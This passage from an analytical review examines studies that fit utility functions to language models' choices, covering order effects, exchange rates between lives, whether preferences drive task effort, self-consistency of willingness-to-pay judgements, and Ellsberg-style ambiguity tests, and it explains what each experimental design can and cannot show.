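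When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always answers "A" counts as choosing each outcome half the time. They interpret such answers as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a neutral answer. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000.

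### What a good fit establishes

Larger models made more consistent choices. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

This accuracy is evidence about the order of the utilities, not the distances between them. Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it names the outcome the model chooses more often. Their formula always predicts the outcome with the higher mean utility, so changing the means without changing their order leaves the accuracy the same.

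Their test of expected utility depends on the distances between fitted utilities. They compared the fitted utility of a lottery with the probability-weighted average of the fitted utilities of its outcomes. Some lotteries had stated chances, while others, such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", required the model to supply its own. The gap between the two numbers shrank as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of −0.68 for the lotteries without stated chances. The test is demanding because the distances come from how consistently a model chooses, and they need not match the distances implied by its choices between lotteries. The shrinking gap shows that higher-scoring models come closer to expected utility, but it doesn't show that they follow it.

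The best-known results are exchange rates between lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices imply a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. They calculate such rates by fitting a curve a · ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives from each country, then finding the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility.

A large exchange rate does not always mean a strong preference. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries, b is 0.46 higher for Japan, and the variances again add up to 1. The model then chooses one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time, but the exchange rate is ten to one, because 0.2 · ln(10) = 0.46. The rate is high because the model hardly responds to the number of lives, choosing two American lives over one just 56% of the time. If a were 1, the same difference in b would give a rate of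 1.6 to 1.

### Do the fitted utilities affect behaviour?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply beyond the forced-choice format, though the answers are still stated preferences.

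*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. It used seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted separate utilities for each model in four domains: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people of different nationalities, saving the lives of animals of different species, and government policies. Across the 28 pairs of model and domain, the utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, with a minimum of 88.9% for any pair.

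Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

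To check that the tasks and judges could register a difference in effort, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt.

| First entry | Second entry | How often the first won, leaving out ties (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) |
| Urged to do its best | Not urged | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
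| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

Preferred outcomes did not clearly improve a model's work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but urging the model to do its best clearly improved it in 25. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it in other settings.

The experiment is good evidence against the natural prediction that a model will write better when it ranks the promised outcome higher. But a model might still care about the outcomes and treat every assignment alike, as a conscientious translator would, or it might not believe in the sponsor. The harmful outcomes did affect quality, which shows that models don't simply ignore the promised consequence. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, so this effect may come from a learned reluctance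 to help with harm.

Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Fitted preferences may therefore be better at predicting what a model recommends than how hard it works.

### One utility for different questions

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still give inconsistent answers about how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (August 2026) tested answers about how much better in six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model read a description of a user's preferences and judged what that user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

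The researchers asked for the most the user would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B, and the flights cost $350 and $280. Flight A is worth $50 more than its price and flight B $20 more, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to be as attractive as A. If the model instead says $60 cheaper, no single utility fits all its answers.

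Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation between answers doesn't explain their results. Every model failed the overall test. Even the best-fitting utility was typically off by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly differed in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 13%.

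The models' judgements were also not always consistent with each other. If a model judges that a user would accept a $20 price change between offers A and C and a $10 change between C and B, its answer for A and B should be $30. The sum differed clearly from the direct answer in 6% of cases for Qwen and 69% for Claude Opus 4.8.

These results concern a model's judgements about somebody else, so they don't refute the claim that the model has values of its own. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price, which could be false for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people's answers about willingness to pay also depend on how one asks. But the study shows that a utility fitted to one type of question may not predict the answers to another, even when both are about the same items.

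### From a ranking to values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Their argument starts from the models' stable rankings, but a model could have a stable ranking without valuing anything. For example, if a model always chose the shorter description, its choices would contain no cycles and a utility function would fit them perfectly.

They can reply that such a superficial rule would not survive changes in wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long passages of code. The utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated. This answers the example of the shorter description well, though they report these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* calls these changes in the form of the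 prompt, and argues that changing the setting where a model is deployed can reshape its preferences.

Forced choice also hides whether a model can compare the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how decisively a model chooses, but an agent without a preference can still choose decisively if it has a fixed way of settling such cases. Their example of the $3,000 and the car doesn't establish indifference either. If GPT-4o were indifferent, raising the sum slightly, to $3,100, should make it choose the money in both orders. If it could not compare the two, it might keep answering "A" over a wide range of sums. The sums they report, $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, are too far apart to distinguish these cases.

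Their main evidence that order effects express indifference is that averaging the two orders made the utilities fit better for many models. That supports treating the answers as ties, but a tie in the data could come from indifference, an inability to compare, or a weak preference hidden by a habit of answering "A". Averaging removes the advantage of the first position, but it can also make real preferences look weaker. If a model would choose x over y 69% of the time without the habit, a strong enough habit could reduce the average over both orders to 53%, which is hard to tell from 50% with ten answers to each question.

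Another difficulty is that the model's choices have no consequences for it. An experimenter can pay a person according to one of their choices, but a model that chooses $10,000 receives nothing. An example in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can affect a model's reasoning. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, whether it preferred $20 or $30, and allowed it to answer "Indifferent". It wrote that an AI can't receive money and several times concluded that "Indifferent" was probably correct. But it also considered that the user might expect the larger sum, and it finally chose the $30. An observer who saw only the answer would take it for a desire for money. Written reasoning may not reveal what produced the answer, but this example at least shows another possible explanation, which is that the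 model chose what it thought the user might expect.

A model may also answer in character. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, and fitted utilities to each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. One model can therefore produce different rankings, and the one it gives without instructions may describe the assistant it was trained to play. Defenders can fairly say that users deal with this assistant, so its ranking matters whether or not the model has deeper values.

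Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, these formulas predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did, which makes it less likely that the ranking is an accident of the fitting method. But a model can contain information about how good an outcome is without that information guiding what it does. This evidence and the forced choices both support the claim that large models evaluate outcomes fairly consistently. There is much weaker evidence that they pursue the outcomes they rank highly.

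### Known and unknown urns

Tak and colleagues also tested whether small and medium-sized versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 avoid ambiguity. In a typical question, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unstated mixture. Drawing a red ball from either urn paid $30, and drawing a black one paid nothing. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mixture nearly every time, far more often than people usually do. One version of Olmo3 seemed neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

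This design can't show that a model is averse to ambiguity, because both urns pay only on red. Let p be the model's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. An expected utility maximiser will choose the known urn every time if p is 0.45, and may still do so if p is 0.5, when the urns are equally good. Tak and colleagues found that some models chose the known urn less often after the researchers altered their internal activity to induce sadness. Either a weaker aversion to ambiguity or a higher p could explain this change.

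The experimenter can rule out a single probability only by also offering the complementary bet, which pays on black. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a version of Ellsberg's problem that offers bets on either colour from either urn. If an agent strictly prefers the known odds whichever colour pays, no single probability fits its choices, as in Ellsberg's three-colour version.

Even this test needs a small change for a model that has to choose, because a model with p = 0.5 could pick the known urn both times to break a tie. The experimenter can make the known urn slightly worse, so that it has 24 winning balls out of 50 whichever colour pays. An expected utility maximiser that chooses it over the bet on red must have p of at most 0.48. If it also chooses the known urn over the bet on black, 1 − p must be at most 0.48, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up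 to one.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models from 2024 or earlier six questions about preferences, one of them based on Ellsberg's work. They asked each question 100 times and classed each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) or neither. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers on five of the six questions, Claude 3 Opus on four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three each. These totals combine ambiguity with other topics, such as how people weigh probabilities, so they don't measure ambiguity aversion. Choosing an urn with a known mix counts as irrational only if the model also chooses that urn for the complementary bet.

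Bini and colleagues also found that telling a model to think as a rational investor who follows expected utility made its answers somewhat more rational. A model's preference for known odds may therefore partly reflect the role it adopts. The model could also be repeating the usual human answer from its training text, since Ellsberg's urns are a standard textbook example. An experimenter could reduce this risk by replacing the urns with an unfamiliar source of uncertainty.

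### Which decision rules the tests can separate

The table shows what each kind of test can reveal, assuming that the model treats the options as real and has state-independent utility.

| Test | What it can rule out | Rules that can still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices between described outcomes | The absence of any stable ranking | Any rule that ranks certain outcomes by utility |
| Lotteries with stated chances | Expected utility, if choices violate independence | Expected utility, maxmin, alpha-maxmin and the smooth model, if choices satisfy it |
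| Known or unknown urn, paying on one colour | A single probability above 0.5 for that colour, if the model takes the known urn | Expected utility with a probability of 0.5 or less, and all the rules in the next row |
| The same urns, paying on each colour in turn, with the known urn slightly worse | Expected utility, if the model takes the known urn both times | Maxmin, alpha-maxmin, the smooth model, and incomplete preferences with a cautious way of choosing |

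The tests of Mazeika and colleagues belong to the first two rows, and the urn test of Tak and colleagues to the third.

Passing the test in the last row would be much better evidence of ambiguity aversion, but it still wouldn't show which rule the model followed. As with the earlier bets on rain, maxmin with a narrow range of probabilities and alpha-maxmin with a wider one could both explain its choices. It's also possible that the model can't compare the urns and chooses the safer one because it has to answer.

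Adding "I can't compare these" as an answer would help detect this last case. Tak and colleagues allowed "Indifferent" in their tests of the expected utility axioms, but they counted indecision as a failure of completeness instead of studying it as a separate answer. None of these tests includes menus of three or more acts, which an experimenter would need to tell maximality from E-admissibility.
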